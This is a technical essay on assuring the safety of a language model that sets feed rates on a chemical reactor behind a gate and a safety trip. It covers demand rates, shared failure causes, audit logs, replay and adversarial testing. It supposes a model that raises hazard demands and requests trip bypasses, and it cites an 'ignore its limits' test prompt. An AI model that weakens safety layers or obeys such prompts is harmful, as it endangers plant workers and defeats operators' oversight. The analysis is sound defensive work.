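Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) combines the reliability of the protection with the demand rate. Kenexis, a process safety consultancy, describes the method in a podcast on IEC 61511. Each scenario starts with an initiating event, and the harm follows only if every protection layer fails. If the layers fail independently, the frequency of the hazardous event is

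f = f₀ × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ,

where f₀ is the frequency of the initiating event.

On the reactor, the initiating event is the vessel reaching 95 °C, and the hazardous event is the vessel continuing to heat beyond that. The trip is the only layer left once the vessel reaches 95 °C. If the initiating event happens 0.1 times a year and the trip fails with probability 0.01, the hazardous event happens 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years. Suppose this is the owner's target.

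The language model can raise that figure without making an obvious mistake. Suppose a cooling pump loses its flow once every two years, the gate still counts two working pumps, and technicians take most of a day to find the fault. One pump can provide enough cooling for a feed of up to 30 kg/min. Operators used to run the feed at 40 kg/min one day in five and at 30 or less on the other days, so one pump fault in five led to a demand, or 0.1 demands a year. If the model proposes 40 kg/min every day, every pump fault leads to a demand. That makes 0.5 demands a year and, with the same safety system, 0.005 hazardous events a year, five times the target.

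To get back to the target, the owner would need a PFD of 0.002, in the SIL 2 band. According to the formula, testing the trip every ten weeks would achieve this, but IEC 61511 sets minimum redundancy for each SIL, which extra tests don't provide. Capping the feed at 30 kg/min would also remove this source of demands.

Vyas and colleagues recommend in their tutorial that a language model stay subordinate to interlocks and safety instrumented systems and never hold execution authority. The reactor's model meets this recommendation and still causes five times as many demands on the safety system. This increase makes the model's behaviour relevant to a containment argument that was meant to hold for any model.

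### When demands come faster than tests

Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD gives a valid hazardous event rate only when tests find most faults before the next demand. With ten demands a year, the next demand after a fault comes about five weeks later on average, usually long before the yearly test. The multiplication gives 0.1 hazardous events a year, although the trip fails only 0.02 times a year. That result is too high because, as Analog Devices notes, the hazardous event rate cannot exceed the safety function's rate of dangerous undetected failures.

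A fuller calculation shows where the simple one breaks down. If demands arrive at random, D times a year, a fault leads to a hazardous event only when a demand comes before the next test. Averaged over the possible times of the fault, this gives

f = λ [1 − (1 − e^(−Dτ)) / (Dτ)].

For the reactor's trip, with λ = 0.02 a year and τ = 1 year, the two methods compare as follows.

| Demands a year | Hazardous events a year, D × PFD | Hazardous events a year, fuller calculation |
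|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.018 |

Proof tests also lose most of their value when demands are frequent. Testing twice a year instead of once would halve the frequency of hazardous events at 0.1 demands a year, but at ten demands a year it would only reduce that frequency from 0.018 to 0.016 a year. This is why engineers specify high-demand functions by dangerous failures per hour instead of by PFD.

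The boundary of one demand a year is a simplification. Ed Marszal of Kenexis, who helps write the standard, calls it technically incorrect because it assumes a test about once a year. A batch plant that tests its trip before every batch may test hundreds of times for each demand, and PFD then remains the right measure. An older definition in IEC 61508, quoted in Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation And High*, also required that demands be no more than twice as frequent as proof tests. If the reactor's owner tested the trip only every five years, that definition would set the limit at 0.4 demands a year, and the model's 0.5 would exceed it.

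The trip's failure rate limits hazardous events to at most 0.02 a year, regardless of the model or how often the vessel reaches 95 °C, provided that frequent use does not wear out the valve and the model cannot affect the trip. This limit is 20 times the target. To meet the target regardless of the model, the trip would need a dangerous failure rate of 0.001 a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is close to the most reliable end of the SIL 2 range.

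### How much the control layer may count

IEC 61511 limits how much of the gap engineers can close by counting the gate as another protection layer if the gate runs in the basic process control system and is not designed to the standard. In the first edition, the claimed risk reduction had to be below a factor of ten. The 2016 edition allows a factor of ten, equal to a PFD of 0.1, according to Kenexis. Kenexis gives the example of a fired heater whose control system turns the burner down to a minimum flame when the flow through the tubes drops. A formal proof of the gate's code does not lift the limit, because the proof covers only the code.

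With the full factor of ten, the reactor can tolerate one dangerous proposal a year, since that leaves 0.1 demands a year on the trip. The model makes about 105,000 proposals a year, and the engineers can't assume in a containment argument that all but one are harmless. They could claim a larger factor for the gate if they designed it to IEC 61511. But if the model made ten dangerous proposals a year, the gate itself would be in high-demand mode, and the engineers would have to specify its failure rate per hour.

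The 2016 edition also lets the owner count only one protection layer in the control system if a failure of that system caused the demand, and at most two otherwise. Suppose a bad setpoint from the model heats the vessel, and the gate and a high-temperature alarm both run in the control system. Both editions predate language models in plants, so an assessor has to decide whether the setpoint counts as a control-system failure. The cautious choice is to count it as one, because the setpoint acts through the controllers. The owner may then count the gate or the operator's response to the alarm, but not both. A hot standby controller doesn't add a layer, because it shares components and firmware with the main one.

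An engineer is also not allowed to assume that such a control system causes dangerous failures less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about 0.09 times a year. This limit is in the first edition, and Kenexis discusses it as it appears in the current one. The reactor's original figure of 0.1 demands a year is therefore near the lowest anyone could claim for control-system failures alone.

### What has to be separate

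Multiplying the layers' PFDs is valid only if the layers fail independently. The table lists what the gate and the trip could share on the reactor.

| Shared part | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Temperature sensor | A sensor stuck at 80 °C hides the rise from both |
| Logic | One frozen controller disables both |
| Feed valve | A valve that sticks open defeats both |
| Engineering access | One account can change the gate's limit and the trip setting |
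| Maintenance | A technician who calibrates two sensors against the same faulty instrument makes both read low |

Even a shared component that rarely fails can cause most of the joint failures. If the gate has a probability of failure on demand of 0.1, the trip has one of 0.01, and their failures are independent, both will fail on about one demand in 1,000. But if they share a sensor that is stuck 0.5% of the time, both will fail on at least five in 1,000.

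IEC 61511 does not require complete separation. In the first edition, a control system that doesn't meet the standard must be separate enough from the safety instrumented system that it can't compromise that system's function. The two may exchange operating information and share a device, such as a valve. If the shared device's failure would both upset the process and create a demand on the trip, the owner must first show by analysis that the overall risk is acceptable. Suppose the reactor's shared feed valve sticks open once in 100 years when the controller needs to close it. The trip can't close it either, so this fault alone adds 0.01 hazardous events a year, ten times the target.

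Kenexis acknowledges that shared hardware is common. Separate hardware may also fail for the same reason. For example, two flow meters with separate connections to a pipe can both stop working if the same deposits plug both connections.

The 61508 Association (2023) warns that if a plant buys integrated control and safety systems, the same people may engineer, modify and maintain both. It calls for separate teams, documents and procedures. A language model that helps both teams would weaken this separation. If engineers use it to draft the gate's limits and the trip's settings, one misreading of the reaction data could make both too high.

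### Errors that cause a demand and disable the trip

PFD calculations mainly cover random hardware failures. IEC 61511 defines systematic failures as those with a definite cause, such as a mistake in a specification or in operation, and notes that engineers usually can't quantify them. Most of the common causes of failure that a language model might add are systematic.

A model could affect the trip's settings. If the vessel often runs close to 95 °C, a model that advises the engineers might recommend a trip setting of 99 °C to avoid lost production. The model's own feed rates may have caused the high temperatures, in which case the model has both increased the demands on the trip and weakened the protection.

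Bypasses have a similar effect. Technicians sometimes disable a trip briefly while they check a sensor. If the model's diagnoses lead to one eight-hour bypass a month, the trip is unavailable for another 96 hours a year, or 1.1% of the time, which more than doubles its PFD. This estimate is too low if the bypasses happen when readings look unusual, because that is when a demand is most likely.

Both problems can occur together if the model misdiagnoses a sensor. With the broken impeller, the temperature climbs while both pump motors run normally. The model might attribute the rise to drifting temperature sensors, keep the feed at 40 kg/min and send an operator a request to bypass the trip. Suppose the operator grants such a request in one demand out of 20. The trip then fails in about 6% of demands instead of 1%. With 0.5 demands a year, the hazardous event frequency is 0.03 a year, 30 times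 the target.

In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation, the agents cannot change trip settings or apply bypasses, and the interlocks use the true state of the plant even when a fault biases the control system's sensor. The trials therefore don't test what happens when an agent does either of these things or when a sensor fault also affects the interlocks. A plant owner can prevent a model from changing trip settings or applying bypasses by giving it no account on the safety system's engineering tools and requiring a physical key for every bypass. The key doesn't help if the person who turns it has no information except the model's diagnosis, so the bypass procedure should require a reading from an instrument that the diagnosis did not use.

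### Harm that no trip prevents

A trip responds when a chosen measurement crosses a set limit, but some harm happens without crossing it. Suppose the model holds the vessel at 88 °C, where the wall corrodes twice as fast as at 80 °C. The temperature never reaches 90 °C, so the reactor satisfies its plant claim and places no demand on the trip. If the owner inspects the wall every eight years, the wall loses the metal allowed for that period in four. The inspection programme is the relevant protection, and its interval has to be based on the temperatures at which the model actually runs the vessel.

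Off-specification product is another example. In Vyas and Mercangöz's plant, it triggers only a low-priority alarm and no interlock. If leftover reactant in the product could harm a customer, the protection is a laboratory test before release. LOPA still applies, with the laboratory test in place of the trip. If the plant makes ten bad batches a year and the test misses one bad batch in 100, a bad batch leaves the site once every ten years on average.

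Trips also cause problems. After a fired heater trips, operators have to purge the firebox and relight the burner. Kenexis notes that this can take a long time and force the units downstream to restart. On the reactor, each extra trip leads to a start-up, which a containment claim for steady running does not cover.

### Finding the demand rate of a new model

The first edition of IEC 61511 requires the owner to state the assumed sources of demand and their rate, and later to compare the assumed rate with actual operation. A newly installed language model has no operating record to support these assumptions. Plant stops in simulation can't provide one, because the researchers injected a fault in every scenario.

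A first year without a demand would show little, since its probability would be 61% if the true rate were 0.5 a year and 90% if it were 0.1. Six years without a demand would be stronger evidence against a rate of 0.5, because the probability at that rate is only 5%, but by then the vendor would probably have replaced the model. An owner with six identical reactors could gain the same experience in one year if all of them ran the same model version under similar conditions. The old rate of 0.1 may be no better supported, since it could come from a single trip in ten years.

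The count of demands should come from an independent temperature record as well as the trip's log. If the vessel passes 95 °C during a bypass, that counts as a demand even though the trip never acts. A trip caused by a faulty sensor when the vessel is at 80 °C does not count.

Engineers can learn the demand rate more quickly from the conditions that lead to demands. On the reactor, the pumps lose their flow 0.5 times a year, and a demand follows only when the feed is above 30 kg/min. After a month, the engineers would see from the feed record that the model runs the feed at 40 kg/min every day instead of one day in five, and they could calculate the new demand rate before the first trip. This method finds only the causes they have thought of. Until the owner has enough experience to detect others, the LOPA can use the trip's failure rate of 0.02 a year as an upper limit on the rate of hazardous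 events, or the owner can keep the feed at or below 30 kg/min.

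## What replay and audit records can show

If the reactor passed 90 °C last night, the engineers can rerun parts of the system using the log of the model's proposals, the gate's decisions and the temperatures, and compare the results. They call this replay, but the term covers three procedures that differ in how exact they can be.

| Procedure | What runs again | What comes from the record | Can it be exact? |
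|---|---|---|---|
| Gate replay | The gate | The proposal, the measurements and the gate's settings | Yes, if the gate is deterministic and the record is complete |
| System replay | Everything except the model | The model's outputs, the sensor readings and their timing | Yes, until the new run departs from the recorded one |
| Regeneration | The model | The model's input | Only on a server built for it, with the same model, software and hardware |

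Gate replay repeats the gate's calculation. If the vessel was at 84 °C with 100 kg of unreacted feed and the model proposed 30 kg/min, the gate's rule gives 84 + 2 + 3 = 89, which is below 90, so the gate must admit the proposal every time. The record has to include the gate's settings as well as the measurements. During the distillation study, Rosenthal added a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ because the column started exactly on a limit and rounding errors of about 10⁻⁸ made the gate report violations at time zero. A replay without that tolerance could refuse proposals that the gate had admitted.

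Engineers can use system replay to test a new gate on an old incident. Suppose the old gate admitted 40 kg/min at 85 °C with one pump working, and the new gate rejects it and stops the feed. Five minutes later the simulated vessel is at 82 °C. The next recorded proposal is 40 kg/min again, but the model generated it for a vessel at 86 °C, and nobody knows what it would have proposed at 82 °C. From this point, the replay no longer reconstructs what would have happened. It is still a fair test of containment, because containment has to hold for any sequence of proposals.

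### Why the same prompt can give a different answer

Attempts to regenerate a recorded output often fail because software usually picks each token at random, favoring tokens with higher scores. A temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always picks the highest-scoring token. A seed fixes the random numbers, if the provider uses it. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that drafts hazard analyses with language models, at temperature zero and with three seeds. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed 128 unsafe control actions every time. Claude Sonnet 4, whose vendor ignores the seed, averaged 253 with a standard deviation of 17. Both models are now old, and Gemini's equal counts don't prove that its texts were identical.

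Rounding can also make a replay differ from the original run. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of addition. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. When a request runs alone, the chip adds the first pair and the second pair in parallel, then adds the two results. When four requests run together, it adds each request's numbers one after another.

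The difference is usually tiny, but if two tokens have almost the same score, it can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. The reactor's model might write 35 kg/min instead of 30 because another user's request arrived at the same moment. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), varying batch sizes are the largest source of nondeterminism. It builds on *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), who ran one prompt 1,000 times on a standard server and got 80 different answers. After they replaced the routines that depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. Willison (2025) quotes their finding that servers without graphics processors have the same problem.

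In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network, other customers' requests can have a larger effect. *DiFR* (2025) explains that those parts have limited capacity, so which ones a token passes through can depend on what else is in the batch.

Tetteh and colleagues warn that providers can also change the weights and routing of hosted models without notice. Rosenthal adds that vendors of closed models eventually withdraw the named version, after which nobody can regenerate its answers. An accident investigation that starts a year later could face either problem.

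A provider may fail to apply the settings a customer requests. Rosenthal asked the host of DeepSeek-V4-Flash to turn off the model's step-by-step reasoning. The host's chat template, the text it wraps around each request, did not apply the setting, so the responses still contained reasoning. Rosenthal therefore distinguishes the requested mode from the realized one. A log of the requests alone would have shown reasoning as turned off. If a host hid the reasoning, the plant would have to infer it from unusual delays or token counts.

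### The price of exact regeneration

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define inference as deterministic if, for a fixed model and server configuration, two requests with the same prompt and initial sampling state must produce scores identical to the last bit at every position that both reach. They tested two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, in their ordinary and deterministic modes. They varied the batch, split long prompts into different chunks, recomputed answers in a different way and reused stored results from earlier requests. The table gives the number of matching pairs out of 784. Where a cell has two figures, they are for two versions of the code that computes attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to each other.

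| Server software | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 784 and 784 | 209 and 447 |
| SGLang, ordinary | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 784 and 402 | 291 and 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

One differing bit counts as a mismatch even if the model would have picked the same token, so these figures don't measure how often answers changed. They show that a plant owner can't rely on a mode's name, because the same vLLM mode matched on every pair with one model and on barely a quarter of pairs with another. Vosti, which Qin and colleagues built themselves, has a machine-checked proof as well as tests. The proof assumes that the compiler and the graphics processor work correctly, and Vosti so far runs on a single processor and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models.

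Determinism also reduces speed. Zhao and colleagues found that routines whose results don't depend on the batch cut a server's throughput by up to 74%. For a batch of 32 requests, each step of text generation took 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4. Their system reduced this to 32.6 milliseconds by processing each prompt alone and then padding every batch to the same size. Its guarantee doesn't cover changes of hardware, software version or number format. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request out of 11 needed a deterministic answer, throughput for all 11 fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens a second.

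At 88.4 milliseconds a step, a 1,000-token answer takes about 88 seconds instead of 19, which is still well within the five minutes between decisions for the reactor. But the owner would have to run the server, or pay for a dedicated one, because a provider with thousands of customers has little reason to slow all of them down for one plant.

A containment argument doesn't require regenerating the model's output exactly. Exact regeneration is more useful for investigating why the model gave the answer it did.

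### What a matching replay is worth

Engineers can use gate replay to test conformance, meaning whether the installed gate follows its specified rule. This works better with a second program that somebody else has written from the specification, because the original program would repeat its own mistakes. Suppose the rule requires a result below 90, but a programmer wrote "90 or below". For 84 °C, 100 kg of unreacted feed and a proposal of 40 kg/min, the result is exactly 90. The original program would wrongly admit the proposal in the plant and in every replay, but the second program would refuse it. Rosenthal's consistency check took its safety margins from the gate's own log, so it could not have caught an error in how the gate calculated them.

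Recorded cases also make a good regression test. After changing the gate, engineers can run a year's 105,000 proposals through the old and new versions and list every verdict that differs. They should be able to explain each difference, and one they can't explain is probably a bug. Most of these proposals come from steady running, though, so few test the gate near its limit.

A thousand identical replays of one case amount to one observation. For example, Rosenthal's gate ended 50 runs at the first step. The runs covered five scenarios and ten seeds, but the disturbances were due at five minutes and the gate's prediction crossed a limit after six seconds. All 50 log entries have the same proposal, constraint and margin, so they should be counted as one intervention rather than 50.

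Matching outcomes may not be evidence about the model. In three other scenarios, all ten of Rosenthal's runs ended with exactly the same deviation from the specification. The gate had replaced every proposal after the first with the specification, so the model's later output had no effect on the column.

A deterministic system can also be consistently wrong. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of a server that satisfies their definition perfectly by returning zero for every score. If the reactor's gate is configured with the wrong heat of reaction, a replay reproduces its incorrect verdicts exactly, and only a measurement from the plant can reveal the error.

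### What the log has to contain

Tetteh and colleagues based their logging rules on a hazard analysis of their own tool, using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis. They found hazards such as unlogged model calls and results from different model versions that a reader assumes came from the same one. Their rules require the tool to log every call without dropping or overwriting entries, write a manifest for each run, record the exact model version, store hashes (short fingerprints calculated from the text) instead of full text by default, and record which written principles the model was given. The rules are for a tool that produces documents, so a plant has to add rules for its physical equipment.

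| Record | Tetteh and colleagues' fields | Additions for the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest, one per run | Software versions; model, temperature and seed; hashes of the system description and of the model's principles; the full command that started the run | Gate version, limits and tolerance; provider and serving software |
| Call log, one line per call | Time; step; model, temperature and seed; hashes and lengths of prompt and response; token counts; delay; errors | Full prompt and response; vessel temperature and unreacted feed; verdict; command sent; setpoint read back from the controller |

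The plant should not adopt the hash-only default. A hash can confirm that a surviving copy matches the original text, but nobody can recover the text from the hash. Running the model again may not produce the same response either, so a plant that kept only hashes could lose the proposal that caused an accident. Tetteh and colleagues chose the default to avoid keeping sensitive data, but a plant can protect that data by restricting who may read the log.

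They also argue that the manifest makes silent changes detectable. This is true of the files that the tool hashes, but if a vendor changes the model's weights and keeps its name, every field in the manifest stays the same. The responses may change, but they also vary when the weights stay the same, so a different response doesn't by itself reveal the change. Misra and colleagues point out a related gap in ADMITBench, whose first release doesn't record the seeds used to generate answers, so its users have to document them separately.

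The log also has to record what ran when something failed. Rosenthal's software never switches to another model or provider after an error. It marks the cycle as failed and stops, so every logged proposal comes from the configuration in the manifest. A plant can't just stop, but it can record in the log when a fallback was running.

If the plant records measurements too rarely, its log can also understate or miss a peak. Rosenthal sampled the column's compositions every five minutes, and in one example the true peak deviation was about 2.7 times the logged one. If the reactor's log recorded temperatures only at decision times, the vessel could exceed 90 °C and cool again between two entries.

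### Missing, misordered and altered entries

Gaps in a log's sequence numbers reveal entries that somebody deleted later, but an event that the gate never logged leaves no gap. To find those events, the engineers need a second source. The reactor's model makes 288 proposals a day, so a day with 280 entries needs an explanation. The controller's own log is a stronger check, because every change in the feed rate should match an entry from the gate or an operator. A change that matches neither may have bypassed the gate.

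The gate should write each audit entry before it releases the command, and refuse the proposal if it can't write the entry. Otherwise a crash between the two steps leaves a command with no record. Under this rule a full disk triggers the fallback, so the safety case has to include it among the fallback's causes.

Entries from different machines may appear in the wrong order if the machines' clocks disagree. Suppose the gate's clock is a minute slow. The gate records its approval of 40 kg/min at 09:59:30, and the controller records a pump failure at 10:00:00. An investigator would conclude that the gate approved the rate before the pump failed, although the approval came at 10:00:30, after the failure. Engineers can synchronise the clocks and log the remaining error. They can also have the controller copy the gate's entry number into its own record of the command, which shows that the gate's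 entry came first even if the timestamps are wrong.

A hash chain makes later alterations visible. The hash function SHA-256 turns any text into 64 characters, and changing a single digit of the text gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. For each new record rᵢ, the software calculates a hash H from that record and the hash before it:

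hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ).

Suppose record 2 contains a feed rate of 40 kg/min, and after an accident somebody changes it to 30. An auditor who recalculates h₂ from the altered record finds that it doesn't match the stored value, and knows that something has changed. If the culprit has replaced h₂ as well, the mismatch moves to h₃, which the software calculated from the old h₂. To hide the change, the culprit has to recalculate every hash from h₂ to the end of the log.

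Somebody with full access to the log can change an entry and recalculate all the hashes that follow, so the hash chain needs an anchor outside the log. The gate might send its latest hash every hour to a machine that another team controls. The auditor then recalculates the chain and compares it with the stored copies. This reveals rewritten entries. It also reveals whether somebody has cut off the last entries, which the auditor couldn't detect from the log alone because the shortened chain is still valid. If the gate handles 12 proposals an hour, the 12 most recent may still be unprotected.

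Tetteh and colleagues' call log stores hashes of each prompt and response but lists no hash of the previous line, so anyone able to edit the file could replace a response and its hash together. Including the previous line's hash in each entry would add little work, but it would not make the entries accurate. If the temperature sensor was stuck at 80 °C, the log would still preserve that reading.

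### Stated reasons

Rosenthal's model returned a written rationale with each pair of targets. The rationale is another output of the same model, so an investigator can't assume it shows what caused the proposal. If the model writes the rationale after the targets, which is the order Rosenthal lists them in, the rationale can't have influenced them. Reasoning written before an answer can influence it, because each token depends on the earlier ones, but the answer may still not follow from the stated steps, and the text may leave out something that affected the answer.

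Stated evidence can also be false. Tetteh and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether hazard analyses covered 29 principles and give its evidence each time. Over 270 judgements, it agreed only moderately with a keyword search, scoring 0.39 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. They attribute this partly to such judges' known tendency to invent evidence. The score doesn't measure how often that happened, and keyword searches also make mistakes.

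A rationale can still be informative. When Rosenthal's model followed the disturbed column away from the specification at one operating point, its rationale described exactly this policy. But the evidence that an ambiguous prompt caused this behavior came from changing the prompt, not from the rationale.

The reactor's engineers can do the same. If the model's stated reason for 40 kg/min is that both pumps are running, they can change the pump count in the prompt to one and run the model again. If it still proposes 40, the pump count probably didn't decide the rate. If they can regenerate outputs exactly, one run of each prompt shows whether the edit changed the answer. Otherwise, they have to run both prompts many times and compare how often the model proposes 40.

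### When a log can prevent harm

A log prevents harm only if somebody or something reads it and acts in time:

detection time + response time < time until the limit.

At 40 kg/min and starting from 80 °C, the reactor has 50 minutes if one pump fails and 12.5 if both do. Suppose an operator needs ten minutes to check an alarm, and the feed valve needs one minute to close. Software that compares the predicted and measured temperatures every five minutes may need ten minutes to detect a failure, because a failure just before one comparison may not show up until the next.

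| Use of the log | Longest time to a closed valve | One pump fails (50 min) | Both fail (12.5 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily review | Over 24 hours | Too late | Too late |
| Hourly review | 71 min | Too late | Too late |
| Five-minute comparison, operator responds | 21 min | In time, at 84.2 °C | Too late |
| Five-minute comparison, automatic stop | 11 min | In time, at 82.2 °C | In time, at 88.8 °C |

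These figures ignore unreacted feed, which would reduce the margins, and with both pumps out the margin is already only 1.2 °C. If entries are reviewed hourly, a failure just after a review would go unnoticed until the vessel was past its limit, even though the average wait of half an hour would leave time to respond to a single pump failure.

If software reads the log and closes the valve in response, it is a protective function, and the safety case needs the same evidence for it as for any other protective function.

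Slower hazards leave much more time to detect them. Years before corrosion made the wall too thin, a monthly review of the temperature record would show that the model was holding the vessel at 88 °C.

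## What adversarial suites and test counts can show

Replaying recorded proposals seldom tests the gate near its limit, so engineers can add an adversarial suite, a set of test cases chosen to provoke failure, such as a request for 999 kg/min or a message telling the model to ignore its limits. The result is usually a count, such as no failures in 200 tests. The count's value as evidence depends on whether the suite tested the model or the gate, and on how the testers chose the cases.

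### Testing a model and testing a gate

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single test can miss a failure. If the reactor's model responds to a misleading pump log with a dangerous rate one time in 20, one test will probably produce a safe answer, but 100 tests will almost certainly produce at least one failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses repeated tests and treats each answer as an independent trial with a fixed chance of failure. The resulting estimate applies only to the tested model version and prompts.

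The gate always returns the same verdict for the same measurements, proposal and settings, so repeating a test adds as little evidence as repeating a replay. Testers need different inputs, which they can write without a language model.

Boundary tests use inputs on either side of the gate's limit. The reactor's rule keeps T + 0.02M + 0.1u below 90, so at 84 °C with M = 100 kg of unreacted feed, the gate should admit 39.9 kg/min and refuse 40. Testers should repeat such pairs at other temperatures and masses, because tests with an empty vessel would not reveal a wrong coefficient for M. DAM's *Adversarial Testing* describes the tests for an open-source robot safety layer, which include values that exceed a limit by a tiny rounding step.

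For partition coverage, testers group together inputs that the gate should treat alike and try at least one case from each group. The temperature reading might be valid, missing or outside the sensor's range. It might also be fresh or stale, and the proposal might be above or below what the rule allows, which makes 12 combinations. This relies on the program treating all inputs in a group alike. If a programmer added a special rule that admits any feed rate below 30 °C, all 12 tests could miss it, so engineers also record which branches of the code the tests have run.

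A simple gate can be checked on every possible input, which is stronger evidence than testing a sample. Temperatures from 0 to 150 °C in steps of 0.1, masses up to 1,000 kg in steps of 1 kg, and the 401 permitted feed rates give about 600 million combinations. At a million checks a second, a computer can compare the gate's output with that of an independently written program for all of them in about ten minutes. A gate that simulates the plant on a digital twin has far too many possible starting states to check exhaustively.

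A mathematical proof can cover every input, but *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes two weaknesses of proofs. A proof may contain an error, and even a correct proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, which may not match the real ones.

Swapping the language model adds little evidence about the gate, because 35 kg/min is the same input whichever model produces it. A second model helps only if it produces a value the first did not, and a tester could have entered that value directly. Swapping models provides more evidence about the software that parses their text and about the models themselves.

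### The limit after a run of passes

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. The chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for large n the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

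| Passes without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the formula to a rule that lets an AI agent work unattended after ten clean approvals. An agent that gets one action in four wrong would earn ten clean approvals in a row about 6% of the time, so ten approvals are too few to rule out such an agent.

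The 95% figure means that a system failing 1.5% of the time would still pass 200 tests in a row in one attempt out of 20. It doesn't mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. The limit is also per proposal, so at 288 proposals a day, a 1.5% failure rate would mean about four failures a day. To show that the reactor's model makes at most one dangerous proposal a year, testers would need about 315,000 passes, which is three years of proposals.

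The formula has two premises. First, the tests must be independent cases drawn at random from the conditions of use. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, require the test generator to produce each case with the probability it has in operation. Second, the system must not change. The test count restarts after a new model version, a reworded prompt or a different gate setting. It also restarts after a repair because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a bad fix can make the software less reliable by any amount.

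A record of past operation can also violate the first premise. If operators reject the model's bad proposals before anyone counts them, a clean record is evidence about the operators. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* makes this objection to the ten-approvals rule. The rule resets the count after every rejection, so it counts only actions that a person has approved.

Testers also have to state what they counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers reported. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In its Gemini report, Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can be used directly in the formula. A "0%" reported without the number of tests can't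 be used either, because it may be a small failure rate rounded down.

### Cases chosen to provoke failure

Testers choose adversarial cases instead of drawing them from the conditions of use, so the results can't be used to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. If a model fails on 15 of 200 hostile prompts, that doesn't mean it fails on 7.5% of ordinary ones. Nor would passing all 200 show, with 95% confidence, that its ordinary failure rate is below 1.5%.

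Even if hostile cases are harder than ordinary ones, the failure rate on ordinary cases may not be lower. A steel beam that holds 20 tonnes will also hold ten, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that software lacks this continuity because it fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, not when stress becomes too high. They regard stress testing as at best an aid to debugging. For example, the reactor's simple pump-counting gate would block 999 kg/min every time and still allow 40 kg/min with a broken impeller.

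Failures in an adversarial suite are much more informative than passes. The containment claim covers every output of the model, so one output that gets past the gate and overheats the vessel refutes it, however rare that output is. A fixed suite also understates what an adaptive attacker can do, because the attacker can study the defence and keep changing the attack until it works.

### A thousand tests worth about ninety-five

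Suppose a tester writes 50 scenarios with 20 paraphrases of each, and the model passes all 1,000 tests. The formula gives a limit of 0.3%. But a model that handles one paraphrase well will probably handle the others too, so the tests are not independent.

The intra-class correlation ρ measures this similarity. It is the share of the variation in results that lies between scenarios, as opposed to between paraphrases of the same scenario. At ρ = 0 each paraphrase is as informative as a new scenario, and at ρ = 1 all 20 paraphrases always give the same result. With m tests per scenario, the design effect is

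DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

and n tests are worth n/DEFF independent ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models and Nested Data* (2026) traces this correction to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 1,000 tests are then worth about 95, and the limit is 3.1%, ten times the original figure.

| Correlation ρ | Independent tests that 1,000 are worth | 95% upper limit |
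|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 345 | 0.9% |
| 0.25 | 174 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% |

Writing more paraphrases of each scenario hardly helps, because a scenario can never count as more than 1/ρ independent tests, which is two here. With 200 paraphrases per scenario, the 10,000 tests would count as 99.5 independent ones. If the tester instead wrote 100 scenarios with ten paraphrases each, the total would still be 1,000 tests, but they would count as 182 independent ones, and the limit would be 1.6%.

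Studies have found correlations of this size. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated the same items ten times each. Correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Neither study concerns unsafe commands, so a plant can't assume these values apply to its own tests.

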